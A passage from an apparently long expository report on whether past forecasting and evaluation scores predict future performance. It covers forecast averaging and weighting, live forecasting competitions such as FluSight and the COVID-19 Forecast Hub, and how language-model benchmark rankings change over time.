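Stock and Watson's counts are consistent with slight persistence. When they included all predictors, not only asset prices, the share that won in both periods was equal to or slightly above what would be expected if winning in one period were unrelated to winning in the other. This held for both variables and all three horizons. For output growth eight quarters ahead, 39% of the first-period winners also won in the second period, compared with 29% of the first-period losers. This advantage is small, and the cases are not independent, because many of the predictors move together.

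Results for single countries vary more. For Italian inflation four quarters ahead, about 60% of the first-period winners also won in the second period, compared with 17% of the first-period losers. For Canada, the corresponding figures were 22% and 43%. With seven countries, two variables and three horizons, some differences this large could arise by chance.

In *Persistence in forecasting performance and conditional combination strategies* (2006), Marco Aiolfi and Allan Timmermann ranked linear and nonlinear models for many economic variables in the same seven countries. They reached a more favourable conclusion than Stock and Watson, finding that models near the top or bottom of the ranking tended to stay there. The two results are compatible, because a model can remain among the best of its group while the whole group falls behind the benchmark, and a model can also keep its rank for a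 few years but not for fourteen.

Aiolfi and Timmermann sorted the models into groups by past accuracy, averaged the forecasts within each group, and then combined the groups using weights pulled towards equality. This method makes use of persistent differences in accuracy without relying on any one model, such as the latest winner.

In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Agostino Capponi and colleagues (2025) argue that forecasters should choose a model and its training window together. A complex model needs a long history to fit its parameters, which brings in more outdated data, while a simple model can do well with a short history. Forecasters who train every model on the same window may therefore reject a good model because the window doesn't suit it. Capponi and colleagues used a tournament similar to that of Han and colleagues, with validation windows that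 adapt to drift. On the returns of 17 industry portfolios, the chosen combinations forecast better than models with fixed training windows. These results show that validation scores can help even with stock returns, but the method is designed not to rely on the latest window alone.

### Why averaging often beats picking a winner

Instead of choosing a model, a forecaster can average the models' forecasts. For any set of forecasts of one outcome,

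(average forecast − outcome)² = average squared error − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the individual forecasts from their average. Suppose the learned model predicts sales of 110, the baseline predicts 96, and actual sales are 100. The squared errors are 100 and 16, which average 58. The average forecast is 103, and each forecast is 7 away from it, so the spread is 49. The squared error of the average forecast is 58 − 49 = 9.

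The squared error of the average forecast can therefore never exceed the models' average squared error. To beat the average forecast with a single model, the forecaster has to find one whose squared error is below the models' average by more than the spread. This is hard if past winners are little better than random picks.

The distributor would benefit if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Treat the errors in the earlier example as root-mean-square errors. If r is the correlation between the learned model's errors and the baseline's, and L and B are the sizes of those errors, the average forecast has an error of

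½√(L² + B² + 2rLB)

| Next quarter | Learned model | Baseline | Average, r = 0.5 | Average, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like quarter 5 | 8 | 10 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| Like the first four | 11.5 | 10 | 9.3 | 10.2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the average is better than either model in both cases, so the distributor no longer needs to decide whether the change in quarter 5 will last. With a correlation of 0.8, the average comes second in both cases, but its regret is at most about 0.5, compared with 1.5 or 2 for picking the wrong model.

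Stock and Watson found this kind of protection in practice when they averaged the forecasts from all the predictors, after dropping the highest and lowest. For US output growth four quarters ahead, the average's squared error relative to that of an autoregression was 0.82 in 1971–84 and 1.01 in 1985–99. Forecasts based on the term spread did much better in the first period, at 0.48, but much worse in the second, at 2.51. For consumer price inflation, the average beat the autoregression in 41 of 42 combinations of country, horizon and period, and tied in the other.

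Stock and Watson suggest that averaging succeeds because the individual relations break down at different times, so the failures partly cancel out. They doubt that the usual explanation, that an average pools information from many sources, is enough when the relations are so unstable. Another of their results supports their suggestion. When they added the term spread to every output model and a measure of industrial activity to every inflation model, the models in each group shared a predictor and tended to fail together, and the averages improved less reliably on the benchmark.

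Averaging can't help much against a failure that affects every model. In 2001–07, the average of all the inflation models had an error 29% above that of the Stock and Watson benchmark. Averaging a good baseline with many poor models usually makes the forecast worse. Fildes and Petropoulos found that averaging isn't always better than choosing a single method when the pool is small and the methods make dissimilar errors.

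### Why equal weights are hard to improve on

Giving more weight to better models seems an obvious improvement. If neither model's forecasts are biased, the weight on the learned model that minimises squared error is

w = (B² − rLB) / (L² + B² − 2rLB)

For errors of 8 and 10 with a correlation of 0.5, w, the weight on the more accurate forecast, is 0.71. The combined forecast has an error of 7.6, compared with 7.8 for equal weights. In practice, weights estimated from past errors often do no better than equal weights and sometimes do worse, which economists regard as a puzzle.

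Equal weights do well largely because the possible gain from other weights is small and the best weights are hard to estimate. In this example, the minimum squared error is 57.1, and equal weights raise it by 3.9. Estimating the weight from n independent observations raises it by about 57.1/n on average, which is 4.4 with 13 weeks. The distributor would therefore do slightly better with equal weights, even if nothing changed between the validation window and the next quarter. Correlation between the errors of neighbouring weeks would increase this advantage.

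Drift adds further error. If the learned model's error returned to 11.5, a weight of 0.71 on it would give a combined error of about 10.0, compared with 9.3 for equal weights. Weights for dozens of models are even harder to estimate, because each weight adds its own estimation error.

Stock and Watson tried six ways of weighting the inflation models by their accuracy over the past ten years. In 1977–84, the weighted averages did slightly better than equal weights, with relative errors of 0.87 or 0.88 compared with 0.89. In 1993–2000, they did worse, with relative errors of 1.09 to 1.12 compared with 1.07. Squaring each model's weight to favour the best models more strongly did not help consistently.

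These figures don't justify giving equal weight to every possible model. Choosing which models to include is a form of weighting, and a forecaster with good reason to think one model is much worse than the others should leave it out.

### Whether markets are a special case

Financial markets differ from most forecasting problems because investors act on forecasts. If many investors learn that a signal predicts higher share prices next month, they buy now, which raises prices right away and removes the later gain. Rossi lists forecasters' attempts to exploit predictability as one reason that predictability changes over time. A trading model with an excellent recent record may attract competitors whose trades eliminate its profits.

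Predictable movements in returns are also small compared with the noise. The annual US equity premium had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points between 1872 and 2005. Even if a predictor really explained 2% of its variance and the forecaster knew the correct coefficients, the model would lose to the historical mean over a 30-year period about 35% of the time. Chance can therefore reverse many rankings in finance, though it is a less convincing explanation for R² values as low as −15% or −29%.

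But output and inflation models also lost their leads, and traders can't make next year's output less predictable by acting on forecasts of it. Rossi notes that policy can eliminate predictability in these cases. If a central bank responds to every sign of rising inflation and keeps inflation on target, those signs will no longer predict inflation, because the policy has removed the movements that the model used to forecast. Other leads ended because economies became calmer or institutions changed, and such changes can affect any series.

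The distributor's problem is easier than an investor's in some respects. The Christmas peak does not disappear when competitors predict it, and a good learned model may reduce the error by much more than 2%. But the distributor may act on its own forecasts. If it runs a promotion whenever the learned model predicts weak sales, actual sales will be higher than predicted, and the model will look inaccurate even if it was right about what sales would have been without the promotion.

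## Live forecasts and competitions, where the future was unknown

Researchers usually compare forecasting models on old data with the outcomes withheld. In a live evaluation, forecasters record their forecasts before the outcome occurs. Live forecasts are stronger evidence of later accuracy, because nobody can tune a model on the result or pick a test period that suits it. A public register of forecasts also keeps the failures on record.

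*TS-Arena* (2025) describes how an electricity forecasting platform ensures that entrants forecast values that are still unknown. At a set time each day, the platform gives all entrants the latest data. They must upload their forecasts before the next value arrives, which leaves them less than 15 minutes for quarter-hourly data. The platform rejects late forecasts and scores the rest once the whole horizon has passed. It also stores every version of the data, so researchers can check later what entrants could have known.

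Testing on dates after a model's release is a weaker safeguard. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) does this for the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones. The released models cannot have trained on the test hours, but the researchers made the forecasts after the outcomes were available and state that this is not a live evaluation. They also keep a live log, in which a program issues each 96-hour forecast a few hours after midnight, when most of those hours are still to come.

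Some forecasting competitions test entrants on past data that the organisers keep hidden, while others collect forecasts before the outcomes occur. In M5, held in 2020, entrants forecast 28 days of hidden Walmart sales from 2016. For most of the contest, entrants could check their scores on the preceding 28 days, and so tune their models to that window. M6, which ran from 2022 to 2023, collected forecasts for 100 shares and funds before each four-week period began.

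### The same model live and in a replay

*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) reports both kinds of result for one model, Influpaint. The model treats a flu season as an image, with weeks along one axis and states along the other, and fills in the weeks that have not happened yet. Lemaitre and Lessler entered it in FluSight, a live challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to forecast flu hospital admissions.

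Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 models live in the 2023–24 season. When Lemaitre and Lessler replayed that season with the final version of the model, it ranked 5th of 33. They had improved the model in the meantime, and the replay used revised admissions figures that no entrant had during the live season. They had also used scores on the replayed seasons to compare design choices.

A model can rank lower in a replay than it did live. In 2024–25, Influpaint ranked 1st of 36 models live and 8th of 43 in the replay, though the set of competing models differed.

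### Google Flu Trends and the latest official figure

Google Flu Trends was a learned model that used counts of web searches to estimate the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness. Google introduced it in 2008 to provide estimates before the CDC's figures came out.

The first version of Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Its developers had few past flu seasons to fit it to, and some of the searches it relied on tracked winter as much as flu. Testing it on the previous winter could not have revealed this fault, because that holdout would have contained no out-of-season outbreak.

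Google updated its flu model in 2009, but the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) cites a February 2013 report that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. *Mistaken Analysis* (Lazer, 2014) attributes the drift partly to Google's assumption that the relation between searches and flu was constant, even though the search engine was changing.

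*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) found that persistence forecasts predicted the share of flu-related doctor visits more accurately than Google's model did. According to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, the comparison ran from March 2007 to August 2015 and included three updates to Google's model. Google closed its flu estimation service in 2015.

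From 2008 on, Google's estimates in this comparison were made in real time. The persistence forecasts were computed afterward, but hindsight could have helped them only through the choice of baseline or the use of revised data.

In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Castle agrees that forecasters should always test complex models against simple rules, but argues that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with adaptability. This matters for choosing a baseline because the historical mean is as simple as persistence but would have responded very slowly to the 2009 outbreak. A learned model that used the latest official figures as an input could also have adapted quickly.

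### How many COVID-19 models beat persistence

Starting in April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and archived them before the outcomes were known. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covers forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, up to October 2021. The baseline's central forecast was that weekly deaths would stay at their latest reported level, with a range around it based on past weekly changes.

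Teams submitted a set of quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. The hub scored them with the weighted interval score, the average over all quantiles of

2 × (I − τ) × (q − y)

where q is the forecast quantile, τ its stated probability and y the outcome. I is 1 if y is at or below q and 0 otherwise. For the median, where τ is 0.5, this is simply the absolute error.

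Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models that had submitted enough forecasts, including the baseline and the hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible forecasts each week. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the baseline and nine did not, including one that tied with it and was itself a version of persistence. The ensemble was the most accurate, with a score of 0.61 relative to the baseline, while the worst model scored 3.17.

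Including the ensemble, 11 models beat the persistence baseline one week ahead and 19 beat it four weeks ahead. At least eight models therefore beat the baseline four weeks ahead but not one week ahead.

Rankings also changed from week to week and place to place. Every model made the best forecast for some combination of week, state and horizon. Two models were often in either the top or bottom quarter, because they gave narrow ranges that scored very well when right and very badly when wrong.

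Some models stayed near the top for longer. Cramer and colleagues divided the pandemic into four phases. The ensemble and three individual models beat the baseline in forecasts both one and four weeks ahead in at least three phases. Only the ensemble and one individual model, UMass-MechBayes, were among the top three in three phases. A good record therefore helped identify a few reliable models, but most of the models that led in one phase did not keep their lead.

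### Weighting COVID-19 models by recent accuracy

The hub's researchers also tested whether giving more weight to recently accurate models would improve the ensemble. Their first analysis, *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2021), covered forecasts from April to September 2020 and found no substantial and consistent improvement.

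They continued testing until the end of April 2021, as *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* describes. If r(m) is model m's recent score relative to the baseline, its weight is

w(m) = exp(−θ r(m)) / sum of exp(−θ r) over all models

When θ is zero, all models get equal weight. When θ is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the model that did best recently, as in a last-window holdout. For two models with relative scores of 0.7 and 0.9, a θ of 5 gives weights of 73% and 27%, and a θ of 20 gives 98% and 2%. Each week, the researchers set θ to the value that would have worked best over the recent weeks.

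Over the nine-month development period as a whole, the weighted ensembles beat an equal-weight median for both cases and deaths. On 3 May 2021, the researchers fixed a version that used the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks, and they tracked its performance until March 2022. It was better than the equal-weight median on deaths but worse on cases, so the development results had favored the better method only for deaths.

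A few models were consistently good at forecasting deaths, probably because they could use reported cases as an early sign. Case forecasts had no comparable early sign, and the models with the best recent scores were often just extending the latest trend. In July 2021, only Karlen-pypm predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The weighted ensemble gave the model more weight just as the model's accuracy fell. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

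Delayed scoring makes this worse, because a model's lead may end before its four-week forecasts can be scored. The researchers also calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight, and found that they were only weakly related to the next week's best weights.

The hub adopted the weighted ensemble for deaths in November 2021. By then it had dropped case forecasts beyond one week ahead from its main ensemble because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

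### Three flu seasons and six weighting schemes

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, applied the same weighting formula to FluSight forecasts, capping each model's weight at 30%. They based the weights on the previous two, four or six weeks and combined the models with a weighted median or a weighted mean. The individual forecasts were made live, but the researchers tested the weights afterwards. The table gives each scheme's score for national hospital admissions, divided by the score of the equal-weight median that the CDC used at the time.

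| Method | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Persistence baseline | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 |

In every season, at least one scheme beat equal weights, but the best scheme kept changing. The four-week median was best in 2022–23 and worst of the six in 2023–24. The six-week median was best in 2023–24 and worst in 2024–25. Using each season's winner in the next season would have done worse than equal weights both times. The first choice was nearly a tie, because the four-week median had beaten the six-week median by only one point in 2,500.

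The equal-weight median clearly beat persistence in every season, with persistence's score 36% to 78% higher (lower is better). This larger difference was much more stable than the small differences between weighting schemes.

Recent weights were more dependable for states and territories, where both two-week schemes beat equal weights in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. Two weeks of forecasts for dozens of places contain much more evidence than two weeks of national forecasts, although nearby places tend to have similar errors. This agrees with the theory that short windows work better when each period has plenty of data. Frutos and colleagues still think the equal-weight median may be the preferred method until some weighting scheme proves more consistent.

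An individual learned model may be less likely than an ensemble to beat persistence. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* replayed the first two of these seasons with ARIMA models, which forecast from a series' past values and errors. Models fitted only to the short hospital record had errors at least about 21% higher than persistence, while those fitted to that record plus additional data had errors 11% to 22% lower.

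### Live benchmarks of foundation models

Researchers have begun to test time-series foundation models on live data. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods on forecasting activity in 400 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In results up to 12 February 2026, the four foundation models took the top four places. The seasonal last value came next on point forecasts, ahead of all five statistical models, but did worst on a score for the full range of possible outcomes. The results cover too short a period to measure how stable the rankings are.

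The first results in *TS-Arena* cover all of 2025 but come from a replay in which each model joined on its release date. The platform rates models with a chess-like system, in which a model gains points when its error is lower than another model's in the same round. Eighteen of 20 foundation models rated above the best baseline, the seasonal last value.

On the usual chess scale, the top model, Chronos-2, should beat the seasonal last value in about 89% of rounds, but should beat the runner-up, TiRex, in only about 53%. As with the flu ensembles, the advantage over the baseline is much clearer than the ranking of the leading models. The stated margins of error don't establish that ranking either, because they come from shuffling the order of the rounds and don't measure how much the ratings might differ in another year.

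*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined rank stability directly, comparing eight foundation models and four classical methods on ten live datasets, including river flow, air quality and cryptocurrency prices. In each of four consecutive weekly snapshots, a different foundation model ranked first at forecasting the full range of outcomes. The paper does not give a correlation between one week's ranks and the next, so it is hard to say how much the rest of the ranking moved.

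Wen and colleagues also report that live rankings differ sharply from those in three fixed benchmarks. Chronos-2 came first in all three but near the bottom of the foundation models live, where Moirai-2.0 came first. They attribute most of this to drift, but the evidence for that is weak. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, which also ranked high in the fixed benchmarks, had the two best average live ranks on root-mean-square error, which scores a single central forecast. On percentage error, TimesFM-2.5 came second of the 12 methods and Chronos-2 fourth, but on forecasts of the range of outcomes, TimesFM-2.5 came only ninth and Chronos-2 seventh.

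Part of the change may come from how the benchmark handles those ranges. When a method supplies only a central forecast, the software treats it as a range of zero width, which scores badly. TimesFM-2.5 was also the best model by that kind of score in *Impermanent*. Moirai-2.0, the overall leader, was not among the four models that led the weekly snapshots.

### Few independent periods and changing entrants

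Live evaluations produce many forecasts but cover few independent periods. Cramer and colleagues had about 17,000 combinations of week, place and horizon to score, but these came from only a handful of national waves, and errors in neighbouring states and weeks tend to be similar. The three flu seasons give only two chances to check whether one season's winner does well in the next.

Entrants also change their models. Influpaint went from 24th to 1st in a year because its developers had rebuilt much of it, so its poor results in 2023–24 came from a different model. Cramer and colleagues note that some COVID-19 teams did the same. Other teams stopped submitting. In June 2021 the hub's weighted ensemble for cases lost a model that had performed well for months, and then shifted weight to Karlen-pypm.

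Unusual events can dominate an average. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, the 2024–25 flu season had two peaks and more than 50,000 weekly admissions at its height, compared with fewer than 25,000 the season before. Larger numbers usually bring larger errors. If each season's score is divided by that of equal weights, the six-week median averages 0.995 over the two seasons, which is very slightly better than equal weights. If the raw scores are averaged instead, it is 1.8% worse, because it did badly in the season with larger errors.

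The COVID-19 case forecasts are a more extreme example. The weighted median scored about 2,387 cases worse on average than the equal-weight median, which is outside the range of the middle half of the differences. A few weeks near the peaks of waves probably account for most of that gap.

The distributor could run its own live test by saving both models' forecasts at the end of week 208 and scoring them after week 221. If it forecast once a quarter, it would need 15 months to collect five results. Forecasting every week would give more results, but the errors would be correlated because the 13-week periods overlap.

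## Language-model scores over time

A language model stays fixed after training, but the material people use it on keeps changing. Researchers can sort test questions by the month or year of the text they are based on and compute a model's accuracy for each period. A forecaster can use the resulting time series to predict the model's accuracy on next month's material, or compare several models' series to choose a model.

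Picking the model with the highest score in the latest period is a last-window holdout, while picking the one with the highest average over all past periods weights every period equally. The models stay fixed between periods, so a change in a model's score comes from the test material or from chance. Some of these tests are not true time-ordered holdouts, because developers often trained the models after many of the test texts had appeared.

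### Predicting the next score

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tests 13 open-weight language models from four families (Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1). It tests the six Qwen3 models again in "thinking" mode, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, for a total of 19 candidates. The 12 datasets include questions about news and company earnings, summaries of medical papers, patent classification and the causes of software vulnerabilities. Ten of the datasets cover more than a decade.

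For each model and dataset, they predicted the next period's score from the earlier ones, using only periods with at least five years or 12 months of unbroken history. The table gives the mean absolute error of some of their methods, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Prediction of the next score | Yearly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
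| Persistence (latest score) | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Persistence had 35.1% less error than the historical mean at yearly resolution and 19.8% less at monthly resolution. Chronos-2, the time-series foundation model, was only slightly better than persistence on yearly scores but clearly better on monthly ones. Exponential smoothing, which averages past scores and gives older ones less weight, did almost as well as Chronos-2 on monthly scores. A single month's score is noisy, and smoothing removes some of the noise while still following changes.

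When Thomas and colleagues used progressively older monthly scores, up to 48 months back, prediction errors rose almost linearly. Large errors grew the most, with the 90th-percentile error rising by 2.5 points.

The gain was larger on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming-contest problems. Thomas and colleagues used published results for 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Forecasting the next month's score with the historical mean gave an average error of 15.5 points. Using the latest score instead (persistence) reduced the error by 45.1%, to 8.5 points. None of the more elaborate methods beat persistence.

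Much of the remaining error could be chance, because the collection has about 44 problems a month. If a model solves half of such problems, random variation in which ones appear can make two consecutive monthly scores differ by an average of up to about 8.5 points, even if the problems get no harder.

### When the better prediction makes the worse choice

Thomas and colleagues also drew up every possible shortlist of a given size from the 19 models. For each shortlist, they used a method to pick the model predicted to score highest in the next period. They counted how often the chosen model was the best and how often it scored more than two points below the best.

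At yearly resolution, using recent scores improved the choice of model. Persistence and Chronos-2 both picked the best model more often than the historical mean did, and methods that accounted for time roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than two points.

At monthly resolution, persistence did worse than the historical mean on both counts, although its predictions were about a fifth more accurate. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of the models' scores to move together. They split each model's prediction error into the average error of all the models in that period and a remainder. The average cancels when models are compared, as the shared luck in two validation scores does, so only the remainder can affect which model is chosen.

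Suppose two models have averaged 70 and 68 in the past, but recent material is harder for both:

| | Model A | Model B | Average error | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past scores | 70 | 68 | 8 | A |
| Latest score | 61 | 62 | 1.5 | B |
| Next score | 62 | 60 | | |

The past average is 8 points too high for both models, so it predicts each score poorly but preserves the gap between them, and the forecaster correctly picks model A. The latest score is closer, at 1 point too low for model A and 2 too high for model B, but these errors reverse the ranking, so the forecaster picks model B, which scores 2 points lower. After subtracting each method's mean error across the two models, the average absolute error is zero for the past average and 1.5 points for the latest score.

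The real data show the same pattern. With the shared part removed, persistence's advantage over the historical mean fell from 19.8% to 3.3% at monthly resolution, but only from 35.1% to 25.5% at yearly resolution. The latest month's scores therefore mostly reflected how hard the new material was for all the models. The remaining 3.3% was not enough to improve the choice, which depends mainly on small differences between the models near the top.

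Sample size probably explains much of the contrast between months and years. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found a rule of thumb for tests that mark each answer right or wrong. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the difference between its score and another model's has a standard error of about

√(p(1 − p)/N)

One of the medical datasets has 10,000 summaries a year but only about 740 a month with usable dates. If p is one half, the standard error is 0.5 points for a year and 1.8 for a month. A model that is truly 2 points better would score lower in about 14% of months, but almost never in a full year.

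Chronos-2 did improve the monthly choices, and it kept a 23.3% advantage over the historical mean after Thomas and colleagues removed the shared error. So the poor monthly result is evidence against relying on one noisy month, but it does not rule out methods that combine recent months or follow a trend.

Averaging the whole history can also fail badly. In one dataset, models classify arXiv papers by their titles. Selecting the model with the best historical mean gave Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 target years, but Qwen3-32B in thinking mode was the best model in ten of them. Llama's lead on older papers outweighed its later losses in the average. This was the study's most severe failure of its kind, so it is not typical.

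Language models must answer the same questions for shared error to cancel, just as forecasts must cover the same dates. On *HumanEval*, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of the gap between two typical models at about 6 points if they answer different questions and 4 if they answer the same ones. It falls to 1 or 2 if the analyst also averages many attempts at each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish such paired differences, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. A forecaster who compares one model's March score with another's June score loses the benefit of pairing.

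### Choosing training data by the latest evaluation

Thomas and colleagues also used recent scores to decide how to train a model. They trained small language models (about 412 million parameters) on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. For each cutoff year, they trained one version on text from the whole record and another on only the latest five years. They repeated this with five combinations of training settings and measured how well each version predicted text from the following year.

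The version trained on recent text usually did better on web pages and on medical papers from PubMed. Neither version had a clear advantage on arXiv papers. Choosing the version that did better in the most recent yearly evaluation on the same kind of text was the right choice in 97% of cases.

On web pages, five-year-old evaluations identified the better version only 51% of the time, about the same as chance. On PubMed and arXiv text, old evaluations remained about as reliable as new ones. One possible reason for the web-page result is that text from five years ago is at the edge of the recent version's training data, while the other version also trained on earlier years.

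The 97% figure comes from favourable conditions. Each evaluation used 67 million tokens, the words and word fragments a language model processes, so sampling noise was tiny. The forecaster had only two candidates to choose between, and where one nearly always wins, as on PubMed, always picking that one would also do well. The five combinations of settings were even easier to compare because their ranking hardly changed between evaluation years.

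In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained the models further on a small amount of PubMed or arXiv text from a single year. The newest year was always best for PubMed, but for arXiv it was best in only 12 of 18 cases. Choosing the year by performance on current arXiv papers cut the average selection regret in the following year by 87%, presumably compared with always using the newest text.

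Recent data also helped in adapting an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify software vulnerabilities. With the same number of labelled examples, training on the latest year instead of all earlier years raised accuracy in the next year by 2.6 points on average. The average gain was positive in all 20 combinations of test year and number of examples.

### Training cutoffs, contamination and harder questions

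A falling score may mean that new questions are harder, or that the model's training data included answers to old ones. The second possibility, called benchmark contamination, is a particular concern for LiveCodeBench because people post solutions online after each contest. *Multi-LCB* (2026), which extends LiveCodeBench to more programming languages, reports that the best models solved about 80% of problems from 2023 and about 60% of those from 2025. Scores fell for every model in every language, and the paper lists both contamination and harder problems as possible causes.

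Harder problems mostly add error that all the models share, which has little effect on the choice between models. Contamination can change the ranking because it raises the scores of only the models that trained on the answers.

Zhang and Stadie used their test on LiveCodeBench to look for a jump in scores at each model's training cutoff. To allow for harder problems, they compared each model with others whose cutoffs came after all the problems. GPT-4o's score fell by an extra 9.0 points at its cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5. The evidence for Claude's drop was weaker once they allowed for the problems' difficulty ratings. They found no clear sign of this effect in four models with later cutoffs.

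A nine-point advantage on old problems could easily put the wrong model first in a historical average. This is a reason to prefer scores from after every candidate's cutoff, even when there are few of them.

Thomas and colleagues checked whether training cutoffs explained their LiveCodeBench result. When they predicted only the scores for months after each model's cutoff, persistence still had 49.4% less error than the historical mean. When they also dropped the earlier scores from the history, the reduction was 39.0%. It was 36.6% when they used the same number of problems from each month. Leaving out any one model family or month made little difference.

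In another check, they tested how well two Gemma 3 models could tell real image-title pairs from fake ones in Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019. Older scores were again worse predictors. All the posts predate the models' training cutoff, so a lack of knowledge about later events cannot be the cause.

Checks based on cutoffs depend on accurate cutoff dates. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated when models' knowledge ends by asking them about dated events, and its estimates sometimes differed from developers' stated cutoffs by months or even years. The checks on LiveCodeBench are also limited because they measure the size of the prediction error, not whether the latest month identifies the best programming model. Scores fell for every model, so much of the 45.1% gain may reflect error shared across the models.

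The wording of questions can also change how scores move over time. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs. When the questions instead asked models to fill in missing words from abstracts, most of the scores fell after the cutoff. Rewriting LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions removed the fall in scores on that benchmark. A benchmark's trend may therefore be a poor guide to a model's future accuracy for users who phrase their requests differently.

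*FinCutBench* (2026) contains 200 questions on financial information for each of 45 months. It also gives these questions to models released before the test period, to measure how much of a decline in accuracy comes from harder questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 46.8 points between the first and last four months of its test window, while the older models' accuracy fell by 3.3 points, so harder questions explain little of the decline.

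When two models have different knowledge cutoffs, a decline of that kind does not cancel out in the comparison, so the model with newer knowledge may score much higher. Most of Thomas and colleagues' datasets are less exposed to this problem because they include the text the model has to work on.

### How well rankings last on other benchmarks

In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied models that search technical documents. They ran the same 203 programming questions on documents collected in October 2024 and again a year later, after the software's developers had reorganised much of the documentation. Most scores fell on two of the three measures, but the ranking of 14 methods largely held.

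How much the ranking changed depended on the measure. The 14 methods form 91 pairs, and the reported rank correlations imply that one pair changed order on a measure of how many relevant documents each method found, seven on a measure that rewards relevant and varied results near the top of the list, and 14 on a measure of how many of the facts needed for an answer the documents covered.

On two of the three measures, the best method changed from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in 2024 to the 4-billion-parameter version in 2025. But choosing the 2024 leader would have lowered the 2025 score by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison also includes BM25, an older formula that ranks documents by matching words and has almost no parameters to fit. All 13 learned models beat it on every measure in both years. As in the live forecasting contests, the lead over a simple method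 was much more stable than the order of the best models.

Scores can change even when the tasks are meant to stay the same. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on computer tasks. An audit found 28 faulty tasks, 12 of which had stopped working properly after the benchmark's release, for example because software they depended on had changed. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents moved by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.958. *MMBench-Live* (2026), an updated test of models that interpret images, also largely preserved the order of models by average score, but agreement was weaker for individual skills.

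These three comparisons involve two versions of a test, so they cannot show how rankings behave over many periods. They also include models of very different ability, which makes a high correlation more likely. Wen and colleagues found that the leading time-series model changed from week to week, which is compatible with these results because the leader can change while most of the ranking stays the same.

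Recent scores are least useful when something is about to change. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* with language-model training runs, which researchers often stop early when they look less promising. In each of 36 pairs, the runs differed by a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training. Keeping whichever run was ahead at that point gave the better final result in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which also had a description of the change, ordered all 36 pairs correctly.
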